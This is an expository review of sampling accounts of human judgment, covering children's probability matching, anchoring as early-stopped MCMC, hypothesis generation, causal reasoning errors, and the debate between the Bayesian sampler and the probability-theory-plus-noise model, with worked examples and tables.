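Children's answers vary a lot, and developmental psychologists have asked whether the variability is more than noise. In four experiments reported in *Rational variability in children's causal inferences* (Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012), preschoolers guessed the colour of a randomly selected block, and their guesses tracked the probabilities of the colours. In the fourth experiment, a two-step random process selected the block, so a colour's probability differed from its share of the blocks. (For example, if a coin toss decides between a bag with one red block and a bag with nine blue ones, red makes up a tenth of the blocks but half of the draws.) The guesses matched the probabilities that the process produced, so the children were not just repeating how common each colour was.

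These are distributions over many guesses, so they mainly support the claim about groups. The evidence on children is also mixed. Icard notes that in many tasks where adults match probabilities, young children seem to choose the more likely option consistently.

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, studied how guesses change as evidence arrives. Under their algorithm, a learner holds one hypothesis at a time, keeping it if new evidence fits and otherwise drawing a new one from the posterior. In one of their tasks, red blocks activated a machine on five trials out of six, green blocks on three and blue blocks on one. Participants then saw a block that had lost its colour, and guessed the colour again after each trial.

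Such evidence never excludes a colour, so the learner has to abandon a guess with some probability. One rule that works is to keep the guess with a probability equal to the likelihood of what just happened. Suppose 18 learners begin with their guesses evenly split, and the machine activates. On average, their guesses change as follows.

| Colour | Guess it at first | Chance of keeping the guess | Keep it | Draw it afresh | Guess it afterwards |
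|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Green | 6 | 3/6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Blue | 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nine learners keep their guesses and the other nine draw new ones from the posterior, which is 5/9 red, 3/9 green and 1/9 blue. The final split of 10 red, 6 green and 2 blue again matches the posterior exactly. But each learner's successive guesses are far from independent. A learner who guessed red will guess red again 93% of the time, compared with 56% for a learner who drew a fresh sample after each trial.

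Bonawitz and colleagues compared the two patterns in three experiments and found that both adults and preschoolers behaved consistently with win-stay, lose-sample. People may also repeat an answer because they want to seem consistent. In either case, a group's answers can match the posterior at every stage even though each member's successive answers depend heavily on one another.

### Before, during or after the inference

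Sanborn and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation in a person's answers: sensory noise, which distorts what the person perceives; computational noise, which arises in the reasoning itself; and response noise, which arises in turning the result into an answer. Response noise includes lapses, such as pressing the wrong key through inattention. Repeating a question is not enough to tell these sources apart, because any of them can change the person's answer.

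Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, therefore varied how much reasoning each decision required. Participants watched 2 to 16 striped patterns, or cards, go by at about three per second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards had come from. The patterns in one deck tended to tilt one way and those in another deck the other way, but with so much overlap that each card was weak evidence. The ideal observer adds up the evidence from all n cards and picks the deck with the highest total. If each card adds a random error with variance σ² and the final choice adds one more with variance τ², the variance of the whole is

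nσ² + τ²

Response noise contributes only to the second term, so it is the same size after 16 cards as after 2. In the experiment, the variability of people's choices rose almost linearly with the number of cards, which rules out response noise as its main source.

This result counts against the simplest sampling theory, in which people calculate the posterior correctly and sample from it only at the end. The response noise that Drugowitsch and colleagues tested included choosing each deck with its posterior probability, which is the same as drawing one sample from the finished posterior. Vul and colleagues use the word "sample" in this sense. The test also allowed for choices that favoured the likelier deck more strongly, much as taking several samples would. Sampling could still explain the data if it happened as the evidence from each card came in.

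Sensory noise grows with the number of cards, so the experimenters had to measure it separately. Poor eyesight could explain people's errors only if they could just barely tell apart tilts that differed by about 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the pictures were the same. In a second experiment, some trials asked without warning about the last card alone, and people could distinguish tilts that differed by 2.4 degrees. In a model that combined all the sources of variability, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

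Apparent noise in the inference could still be a consistent mistake, such as giving too much weight to recent cards. A third experiment repeated exact sequences of cards to separate consistent mistakes from random ones. Its analysis included 18 participants, who did not know that sequences recurred. Systematic biases accounted for 33% of the departure from optimal choice with two decks and 37% with three, and random variation in the inference accounted for almost all the rest. With two decks, people lost 29% of the information in each card to this random variation. The analysis allowed for lapses. Accuracy was stable throughout the sessions, so neither practice nor fatigue explains the result.

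Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, found that people were right 77% of the time in a sequential categorisation task, whereas optimal inference with the same sensory errors would have been right 87% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues report that Stengård and van den Berg (2019) found computational imperfections of a similar size in visual search when people could look for as long as they liked, but that sensory noise mattered more when viewing time was short.

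Choices between gambles involve almost no sensory noise, because participants read the odds and prizes as numbers. Sanborn and colleagues cite a review which found that people reversed about 25% of their choices when they saw the same pair of similarly valued gambles again. Some of these reversals reflect a drift towards safer options over a session, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent after researchers allowed for that drift.

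Response noise alone does not explain these reversals either. People very reliably choose the better gamble when it is at least as good as the other in every respect, whereas random errors added to each gamble's value should often lead them to pick the worse one if the expected values are close. For example, a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 has an expected value of £5.50, and one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10 has an expected value of £4.50. If both gambles used the same 100 numbered tickets, with the big prizes on the lowest numbers, the better gamble would pay at least as much on every ticket, so a person who imagined one ticket at a time and compared the two payments would never prefer the worse gamble, however few tickets they imagined.

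Besides sampling, Drugowitsch and colleagues consider two other possible sources of the noise in their task. Memory for the accumulated evidence could blur with time, in which case showing the cards faster would reduce the variability. Or the brain could struggle to process cards that arrive in quick succession, in which case showing them faster would increase it. Neither kind of imprecision has to depend on where a person's thinking began, whereas a local sampler that stops early should give answers that lean towards its starting point.

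## Starting points and local search: anchoring and missing hypotheses

A local sampler that stops early tends to give answers near the point where it started. Suppose someone's posterior for an unknown quantity has its centre at m = 100, but a number they have just heard makes them start at x₀ = 40. At each step the sampler moves, on average, a fifth of the way towards the centre, with some random noise on top. The expected distance from the centre then shrinks by a factor of r = 0.8 per step, so after t steps the expected value is

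m + rᵗ(x₀ − m)

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 40 | 52 | 80 | 94 | 99 |

Averaging the samples makes the error worse, because the average includes the earliest ones. The first five have an expected average of about 68, while the fifth alone has an expected value of 80. Averaging across people cancels the noise, which differs from person to person, but not the error from a shared starting point. A thousand people who start at 40 and stop after five steps will still average about 80, while another thousand who know just as much but start at 160 will average about 120.

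In a 1974 study, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people if African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the UN's members, and then asked for an estimate of the true figure. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than people who had seen 10. This anchoring effect is robust for factual questions. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that a replication project with 36 samples found stronger effects than the original study.

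### Anchoring as a trade between time and error

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust it, but usually not far enough. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people adjust by MCMC and that stopping early can be sensible, because decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the starting point has lost its influence. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, developed this idea into a model of ten findings about anchoring. For example, Americans asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and lower it. In the model, the person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it by a rule like that of the Metropolis-Hastings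 algorithm. The number of steps minimises the sum of a penalty for time and the expected penalty for error.

The chain above shows how this works. Suppose that each unit of error costs one point and each step also costs one point. A further step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so it is worth taking only while the gap is larger than 5. Someone who starts 60 units away should stop after 12 steps, with an expected gap of about 4. If time pressure raises the cost of a step to four points, they should stop after 5 steps, with a gap of about 20. If the penalty for errors then also rises fourfold, 12 steps are best again. (The calculation leaves out the noise, which makes the later steps worth even less.)

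People cannot know how far an anchor is from the answer without knowing the answer, so Lieder and colleagues assume that people choose in advance a number of steps that works well on average. A fixed number of steps leaves an error proportional to the starting distance. Russo and Schoemaker (1989) found that anchoring does increase with distance at first, but Chapman and Johnson (1994) found that the increase slows when anchors are absurdly high. The simple chain does not reproduce this slowing.

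Several findings fit the idea that people stop early to save effort. Time pressure, a second mental task and alcohol all make people adjust less. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes a task by Bruckner and co-workers in which participants try to catch bags dropped from a helicopter hidden by clouds. Children and older adults stay closer to an irrelevant starting position and repeat their previous answer more often. In Bruckner's model, both tendencies result from smaller batches of samples. According to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, people repeat their last answer if they start sampling from it, and lean towards a position set by someone else if they start there instead.

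Paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from anchors they had thought of themselves, such as 212°F, but usually made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Epley and Gilovich concluded in 2006 that supplied anchors work through a different mechanism. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson then found in 2010 that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor if people know which way to adjust. A sampler could produce this pattern if payment makes people take more steps. Someone who starts at 212°F knows that the answer is lower, so most accepted changes go down and extra steps bring the estimate closer to the answer. If the anchor is already in the middle of the values a person finds plausible, accepted changes go in both directions and extra steps barely move the average.

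In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the trade-off between time and accuracy directly. In two experiments, people adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were penalized, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. Very high stakes hardly reduced anchoring in Enke and colleagues' experiments in Nairobi, but the model could account for that result if the participants did not know which way to adjust.

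Other explanations of anchoring don't involve a chain. The leading one is selective accessibility, which *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* describes as drawing information from a biased pool. Someone who considers whether the figure could be 65% thinks of facts that would make it high, and those facts then shape the estimate. On this account, more effort brings up more facts of the same kind, which would explain why paying people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports seven studies with 5,279 participants in which people also avoided adjustments that looked extreme. They were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15, although the maximum was irrelevant. Nothing in a sampling model would produce this effect. Anchoring probably has several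 causes, and stopping the chain early is at most one of them.

### Naming typical and untypical cases

A sampler can also start from a case that a question mentions. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) told people that a scene contained an object, such as a table, and asked how likely it was to contain another object whose name began with C. Some questions gave only this description. Others named typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) or atypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) before adding "or any other object" beginning with C. All three versions describe the same event, so the answers should be the same.

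An invented example shows why a sampler's answers differ. Suppose the scene has one hidden object. It is a chair with probability 0.5, a canoe with probability 0.01, or one of nine objects that don't begin with C, which share the remaining 0.49 equally. The correct probability that the object begins with C is therefore 51%. At each step the sampler proposes one of the other ten objects at random, and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. When it is at the chair, it moves only a tenth of the time, because every other object is much less probable. At the canoe it accepts any proposal, and nine of the ten possible proposals don't begin with C. The judged probability is the share of samples, including the starting one, that begin with C.

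| The question names | The sampler starts at | Average answer, 6 samples | Average answer, 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | A random draw from the correct probabilities | 51% | 51% |
| A typical example | Chair | 81% | 55% |
| An untypical example | Canoe | 37% | 49% |

The formula from the start of this section also gives the probability that the sampler is at the chair. This probability approaches m = 0.5 with r = 0.8, starting from x₀ = 1 if the sampler started at the chair and from x₀ = 0 if it started at the canoe.

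Psychologists call the increase from typical examples subadditivity and the decrease from untypical ones superadditivity. Dasgupta and colleagues found both in their first experiment, with 59 participants. In their second, with 180 participants, they used the same examples in different scenes. A coffee maker is typical in a scene with a sink and untypical in one with a road, and the reverse is true of a crosswalk. Untypical examples lowered the estimates in both kinds of scene, but typical ones did not raise them.

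Some simpler explanations cannot account for both effects. Support theory, an older account, holds that people judge descriptions of events and neglect whatever a description leaves out. This explains why naming examples can raise a judgment, but not why it can lower one. An algorithm that draws its samples independently also cannot explain lower judgments, because naming a canoe can only add an object beginning with C to the count. Plain anchoring can explain lower judgments, since a person might anchor on the low probability of a canoe, but it cannot explain higher ones. A chair is also less probable than the whole set of objects beginning with C, so anchoring on it should not push the estimate above the answer to the question without examples.

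The tests of sample size were less clear. If people take fewer samples under pressure, both effects should grow. In a third experiment, participants had 5 seconds instead of 20, and subadditivity grew but superadditivity did not grow significantly. In a fourth, they had to remember three digits, and superadditivity grew but subadditivity did not. The best-fitting N fell from 230 to 170 under time pressure and to 110 under the memory load. But Dasgupta and colleagues also fitted the number of hidden objects, which fell from 6 to 3 and 2 in the same conditions, so the decline in N is not a clean measure of the change in sample size.

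Even 110 samples is far more than the one to ten in earlier sections. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that a chain often repeats hypotheses, so the number of different ones is much smaller. This is a fair point, but it means that N has no fixed meaning across models. Two hundred steps would also take 40 seconds at the 0.2 seconds per sample assumed earlier, twice the time limit, so each step would have to be much quicker.

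### Finding hypotheses and receiving them

People come closer to Bayesian answers when someone gives them all the hypotheses than when they have to think of their own. In Dasgupta and colleagues' main example, the hypotheses are the 256 possible combinations of eight diseases. A short chain misses most of them, and any hypothesis it never visits gets a probability of zero. With a short, complete list, the chain soon visits each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its probability, wherever it starts.

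A partial list of hypotheses can make people's judgments worse. People judge hypotheses more probable when someone else supplies them than when they think of the same hypotheses themselves. In the model, a person who has to find the two best diagnoses visits many alternatives during the search, while a person who is given them starts at a highly probable hypothesis, rejects most proposals and so considers few alternatives. Koehler found in 1994 that the difference disappears when the question specifies all the alternatives, as the model predicts.

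True but weak evidence for a hypothesis can also lower its estimated probability. Suppose a patient has fever, nausea and fatigue, and the question is whether a gastrointestinal disease is the cause. Learning that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer should raise the probability slightly. Dasgupta and colleagues represented this evidence by raising the prior for stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06 and starting the chain at that diagnosis. Because the diagnosis was unlikely, the chain soon left it, often for diseases that weren't gastrointestinal, and the estimate fell. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman had reported the same mistake in people in 2011.

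### Errors about causes

*A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (Davis and Rehder, 2020) applies local sampling to a persistent error in reasoning about cause and effect. Suppose someone emails two colleagues, Ann and Ben, who each read 80% of the emails they receive, independently of each other. If we know that the email went out, learning that Ann has read it doesn't change the 80% chance that Ben has. Yet people tend to think Ben is more likely to have read it if Ann has.

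In Davis and Rehder's mutation sampler model, people imagine complete states of affairs, such as "a message was sent, Ann read it, and Ben did not". Each new proposal changes one element of the current state. Sampling starts with everything either present or absent, because these two states come to mind easily and fit the causal relations. People then take about a dozen samples, which is too few to remove the influence of the starting state.

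The error follows from this bias. Suppose the sender emails on half of all days, colleagues can't read an email nobody sent, and many people each draw four samples, with half of the people starting from each extreme. Among the sampled states in which the email was sent, Ben has read it in 90% of those where Ann has read it and 83% of those where she hasn't. The correct figure is 80% in both cases. Half of the chains start in the state where both have read the email, so the sampler visits that state too often.

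Davis and Rehder compared the mutation sampler with standard causal models on judgments from over 1,700 participants, in tasks that included prediction, categorisation and choosing interventions, and the sampler consistently fit better. But people may have reasons for their apparent mistake, which Sobel and his co-authors explain by hidden causes. If Ann has not read the email, perhaps the mail server is down, in which case Ben has not read it either. Someone who suspects such a cause is right to treat the two readings as related, and would do so however many samples they drew.

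### Near values repel and distant ones attract

Starting-point bias alone always pulls an answer towards the start, but some comparison values push answers away, an effect vision researchers call repulsion. In an experiment in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, people first judged whether a set of lines was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference line, then reproduced the tilt. Their reproductions were biased away from the reference, most strongly when the true tilt was close to it.

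Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*, found both effects in two experiments with 200 adults in total. In the first, participants decided whether a display had more or fewer dots than a comparison value, and on some trials then estimated the number. Their estimates shifted toward distant comparison values and away from near ones. The same pattern appeared in cognitive judgments, so a simple division between perception and cognition does not explain it. No leading theory of either effect predicted both.

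*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) explains the pattern by adding a stopping rule. The sampler starts at the comparison value and continues until the samples on one side of that value outnumber those on the other by a set amount. The person then reuses these samples for the estimate.

As a simple example, suppose the comparison value is 25 dots and each sample is independently 30 with probability 0.6 or 20 with probability 0.4. The average sample is 26. If the person stops when one side leads by two samples, the higher side wins with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The last sample is always on the winning side, so its average is 0.69 × 30 + 0.31 × 20, or about 26.9. The estimate has moved away from 25 because the person never stops while the evidence is balanced.

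Suppose the comparison value is 60, and the sampler moves from there towards 26 as in the first example, with r = 0.8. The first two samples will probably both lie below 60, which is enough to answer "fewer". The expected value of the second sample is 26 + 0.64 × 34, or about 48, so the estimate is much too high. A nearby comparison value also keeps the samples close to it, but the stopping rule has the larger effect.

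In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, anchoring disappeared when the samples were independent, and repulsion disappeared when the number of samples was fixed. Their explanation is precise, but they devised it after seeing the results. Researchers could test its further prediction that people who draw more samples before deciding should show less of both effects.

### One algorithm or several?

As the University of Warwick researchers acknowledged, theorists had used different algorithms for different biases. The models in this section differ in three respects.

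| Model | Where sampling starts | How it proposes the next sample | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieder and colleagues | The anchor | A small change to the number | After a number of steps set in advance |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | The examples in the question, or a draw from the prior | At random from all hypotheses, when fitted to the experiments | After a fixed number of steps |
| Davis and Rehder | Everything present or everything absent | A change to one element | After about a dozen samples |
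| Zhu and colleagues | The comparison value | Usually a small change, sometimes a large jump | When one side leads by a set amount |

All four rely on MCMC, and a single version of it can explain many effects without a separate algorithm for each. In Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison, MCMC with local proposals accounted for all seven effects they considered, including anchoring and the crowd within. MCMC with proposals drawn from the whole space accounted for all but anchoring, and independent sampling clearly accounted only for subadditivity.

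The objection still applies to the other choices. A sampler that takes a number of steps set in advance cannot produce repulsion, so the stopping rules of Lieder and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues cannot both be right for the same task. The starting point is easy to justify when a question mentions a number, but a theorist has much more freedom in choosing it when the question does not. Researchers still have not settled on one sampler. Castillo and colleagues report that one algorithm best matched people's repeated estimates of a time interval, while another best matched their attempts to list heights at random.

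A stricter test would measure the sampler in one task and use the result to predict people's answers in another. In the simple chain, the factor r that determines how quickly an anchor loses its influence is also the correlation between successive samples once the chain has settled. If people report individual samples, researchers could estimate r from a series of answers given without an anchor, then predict how strongly an anchor would affect the same people after a given number of steps.

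## Correcting for small samples: the Bayesian sampler and its rival

Many sampling models take the share of samples that include an event as the person's judgment of its probability. This works badly when there are few samples. Someone who imagines a single throw at a fairground coconut stall would have to conclude that knocking a coconut down is either certain or impossible. With three samples, the only possible answers are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and the person would judge an event impossible if none of the samples included it. Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of being within 0.02 of the true probability.

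*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people correct for small samples by combining them with a general expectation about probabilities. The model explains several errors of judgment as side effects of this correction. An older model attributes the same errors to misread samples. Because the two models make almost identical average predictions, much of the research has tried to tell them apart.

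### A prior for probabilities

The Bayesian sampler starts with a prior over probabilities, which is the same for every question. Zhu and his co-authors use the symmetric beta distribution, Beta(b, b). If b is 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely under this prior. If b is above 1, values near one half are more likely, and if b is below 1, values near 0 and 1 are more likely.

Suppose a person draws N independent samples and S of them include the event. Bayes' rule turns the prior into Beta(b + S, b + N − S), and the person reports the mean of this distribution:

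(S + b) / (N + 2b)

The effect is the same as adding 2b imaginary samples, half of which include the event. With b = 1, one successful throw at the coconuts gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. If p is the underlying probability, meaning the proportion that an unlimited number of samples would give, then S averages Np. The average judgment is therefore

[N / (N + 2b)] × p + b / (N + 2b)

This formula leaves a probability of one half unchanged, raises lower probabilities and lowers higher ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern and call it conservatism.

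The correction makes judgments more accurate on average if the prior is about right. With five samples, b = 1 and all values of p equally common, it reduces the average squared error from 0.033 to 0.024. But it increases the error when p is below about 0.13 or above 0.87. For example, someone who imagined five losing lottery tickets would put the chance of winning at one in seven. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a generic prior is not the best choice when a person knows what kind of event they are judging.

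### How a conjunction can seem more probable than its parts

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that the fallacy rate is usually 50% or lower in studies that rule out misunderstandings. The rate was between 10% and 50% in experiments that used bets or added the option "bank teller and not a feminist", and between 20% and 40% when the question asked for a number of people.

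The Bayesian sampler produces the conjunction fallacy if people take fewer samples for conjunctions than for single events. Zhu and his co-authors think this is likely because people must check two statements against each sample when judging a conjunction. Suppose b = 1, a single event has an underlying probability of 0.10, and a conjunction that includes it has a probability of 0.08.

| | Underlying probability | Samples | Average judgment |
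|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.10 | 5 | (0.5 + 1)/7 = 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.08 | 3 | (0.24 + 1)/5 = 0.25 |

The smaller sample gives the prior more influence, which pulls the conjunction further towards one half. If the person draws separate samples for the two questions, the conjunction gets the higher answer about 66% of the time. With five samples for each question, this would happen only 22% of the time, entirely by chance, and the average answers would be in the right order.

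A person who checked both statements against the same samples could not commit the fallacy, because every sample that includes the conjunction also includes the single event. This makes it harder for the model to explain why the fallacy is often more common when people choose between the two statements, and could easily reuse their samples, than when they estimate each probability. Zhu and his co-authors suggest that people remember only a summary of earlier samples and draw more samples when they have to give a precise number.

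The generic prior also has a logical flaw. If all probabilities are equally likely for "icy and frosty" and for "icy and not frosty", they cannot also be equally likely for "icy", whose probability is the sum of the other two. A coherent person would start with a prior over the four possible combinations. With b = 1, this would give a conjunction half an imaginary sample instead of a whole one. The average judgment of the conjunction in the table would then be 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the fallacy would disappear from the averages. Zhu and his co-authors suspect that people use the cruder prior because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or a conjunction. For example, success at the coconut shy might also require the coconut to stay intact. This is plausible, but the model then explains the fallacy only by assuming an incoherent prior.

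### Misreading samples

In the older model, probability theory plus noise (PT+N), people take raw frequencies but misread some of their samples. Costello and Watts assume that each remembered episode carries a mark showing whether the event occurred, and that a person misreads each mark with probability d. If someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them rainy, and d is 0.1, they will on average recognise 9 of the rainy days and mistake 9 of the 90 dry days for rainy ones. They will therefore judge the probability of rain to be 18%. In general, the average judgment is

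(1 − 2d) × p + d

Errors push low probabilities up because there are more dry days to misread than rainy ones, and they push high probabilities down for the same reason in reverse. The formula is identical to that of the Bayesian sampler if

d = b / (N + 2b)

For b = 1, five samples correspond to d = 1/7 and three to d = 1/5. PT+N with these error rates gives the same averages of 0.21 and 0.25. In the first version of PT+N, d was the same for every kind of event, so the estimate for a conjunction could exceed the estimate for its less probable part at most half the time. Costello and Watts later allowed a higher error rate for conjunctions and for disjunctions (statements that at least one of two events will happen), just as the Bayesian sampler can use fewer samples for them.

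Both models also explain why people's judgments of the parts of an event often add up to more than their judgment of the whole. With n mutually exclusive parts and the same d throughout, the excess is (n − 1)d. If d is 0.1 and someone judges four causes of death separately, the four answers will on average add up to 0.3 more than a single judgment of all four together. Judgments of an event and its opposite should still add up to 1, because errors raise one as much as they lower the other, and people's answers fit this prediction. Neither model explains why naming untypical examples within a single question lowers the answer, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to where sampling starts.

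### Probabilistic identities

Costello and Watts tested PT+N with probabilistic identities, which are combinations of judgments that probability theory requires to equal zero. For example, the probability of cloud plus the probability of frost, minus the probability of both and the probability of at least one, must equal zero. Under PT+N, each judgment averages (1 − 2d)p + d. The terms containing p sum to zero because of the identity, so any remainder comes from the d terms.

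| Combination of judgments | Terms added | Terms subtracted | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | 2 | 1 | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | 2d |

In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland, for 12 pairs of events. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 51%. Yet the first combination in the table averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 100 points. An average this close to zero is difficult to explain if people use rules of thumb that do not follow probability theory, because the errors in four separate judgments would have to cancel.

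The results of the second experiment, with 66 people in the analysis, fit the predictions less well. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should also have averaged zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together averaged −0.01, but that is because two deviations of nearly four points cancel out. The later version of PT+N can explain such deviations. If the error rate is higher by Δ for conjunctions and disjunctions, the first combination should average 2Δ × (P(A) + P(B) − 1). With Δ = 0.05 and two events whose probabilities add up to 0.6, that is −4 points. The other predictions fit the data well. The four identities with one uncancelled d had similar averages, and the two with 2d averaged almost exactly twice as much.

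The experiment also showed that people with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). Costello and Watts regard this as evidence that noise causes the fallacy, but part of the correlation results from how they estimated d. They based the estimate partly on the second combination in the table, which is positive for anyone who rates "A and B" above A.

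### Objections to the noise model

Critics published two commentaries on PT+N in 2016, and Costello and Watts replied to both that year. Nilsson, Juslin and Winman favour a model in which people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, with more weight on the lower one. The average of two unequal values is always above the lower one, so this model predicts the conjunction fallacy at least half the time. But the fallacy is reliably rarer than that for some conjunctions. PT+N allows for this, because misreading seldom reverses the order of two probabilities that are far apart.

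Crupi and Tentori raised a harder case, in which people sometimes judge C more probable than B given that A is true, but also judge "A and B" more probable than "A and C". A model that only pulls both kinds of judgment towards one half cannot produce this reversal. Costello and Watts replied that PT+N can produce it with suitable parameter values, because it treats conditional probabilities differently from other probabilities. Zhu and his co-authors concede that the basic Bayesian sampler cannot, and they expect that where sampling starts and how samples depend on one another will explain it.

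Costello and Watts have also answered the objection that PT+N cannot explain why question order affects people's answers. In a 2018 extension of the model, earlier questions make some samples more likely to come to mind. In 2019 they showed that a particular level of noise has the same average effect as a uniform prior. Zhu and his co-authors extended this result to other symmetric priors.

### Conditional probabilities

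The two models make different predictions about questions such as "If it is frosty, what is the probability that it is also icy?" In PT+N, a person counts the samples they read as both icy and frosty, then divides by the number they read as frosty. Misreading affects both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and judges the probability of ice on those days in the same way as any other probability.

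Suppose ice and frost each have a probability of 0.2 and occur together with probability 0.16, so the probability of ice on a frosty day is 0.8. With d = 0.1, the Bayesian sampler gives an average judgment of 0.74 and PT+N gives 0.56. PT+N is lower because nearly a third of the days the person reads as frosty were not frosty.

Zhu and colleagues tested this difference with identities such as

P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A)

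PT+N predicts an average of zero, because the first two terms add up to the proportion of samples that the person reads as A. The Bayesian sampler predicts zero if the events are independent, a positive value if they are rare and strongly correlated, and a negative value if they are common and strongly correlated. In the ice and frost example, it predicts 0.036.

In one experiment, 59 people answered 40 questions about English weather three times each. Half of the questions concerned the rare pair "icy" and "frosty", and half the common pair "normal" and "typical". The four identities that distinguished the models were all positive for the rare pair, and three were reliably negative for the common pair, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 participants, compared with 18 for PT+N and one for raw frequencies.

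The choice of events weakens this result. "Normal" and "typical" are near synonyms, so people may have taken "normal or typical" as one description rather than two alternatives. But leaving out the questions with "or" did not change the conclusion, and the key identities do not involve those questions. In another experiment, 84 people answered questions about more weakly related pairs (cold and rainy, windy and cloudy). The identities were then close to zero, as both models predict. The Bayesian sampler still gave the best fit to the average answers for 52 participants, and PT+N did for the other 32.

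The individual answers, as opposed to each person's averages, did not clearly favor either model. The Bayesian sampler fitted them better when Zhu and his co-authors capped the number of samples at 17. With a higher cap, the two models did about equally well in the experiment on ice and frost, and PT+N did better in the other experiment. The results for conditional probabilities also do not show that people use a prior. PT+N could adopt the same account of conditional probability, with the person imagining frosty days and then misreading some of them. All its average predictions would then match the Bayesian sampler's.

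### The spread of repeated answers

Variability in people's answers might distinguish a prior from misreading, even if averages cannot. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, start from the fact that misreading happens while a person collects samples, whereas a prior acts afterwards. If an event never occurs in any sample, a person who misreads will still sometimes count it once or twice, so their answers vary. A person with a prior will count zero every time and always give the same answer, slightly above zero. With five samples and b = 1 (or d = 1/7), the models make the following predictions.

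| Underlying probability | Average judgment in both models | Standard deviation, PT+N | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16 points | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 21% | 18 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22 points | 16 points |

In both models, answers vary most when their average is near 50%. This inverted-U curve is the mean-variance signature. If m is the average judgment, the variance in PT+N is m(1 − m)/N. In the Bayesian sampler it is

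[m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] / N

Researchers can therefore plot the variance of a person's repeated answers against m(1 − m) and fit a straight line without knowing p. The slope is 1/N in both models, but the intercept is zero in PT+N and negative in the Bayesian sampler.

This tests a sampling version of PT+N, which differs from Costello and Watts's original. In the original, a person reads every relevant episode in memory, so misreading is the only source of randomness. The variance is then the same for every event, which conflicts with the inverted U. Models that calculate one fixed answer and add random error of constant size have the same problem.

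Sundh and colleagues applied the method to both earlier experiments and to two new ones, in which people answered each question three times. One of the new experiments asked about single future events, such as an early general election in Britain. The line started below zero in all four experiments.

| Experiment | N | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (icy and frosty, normal and typical) | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
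| 2 (cold and rainy, windy and cloudy, warm and snowy) | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 (new weather questions) | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 4 (future events) | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

These values of N are well below the medians of 10 and 48 from fitting individual answers in the first two experiments. Sundh and his co-authors generated artificial data with known sample sizes and found that the older method overestimated N by about 20 on average, while the new one was off by less than 1. The estimates are also in the range that Vul and colleagues consider sensible when each sample takes time or effort. However, they rest on the assumption that samples are independent, and would be too low if people's samples were autocorrelated. People who remembered and repeated their first answer would also seem to have taken more samples than they did.

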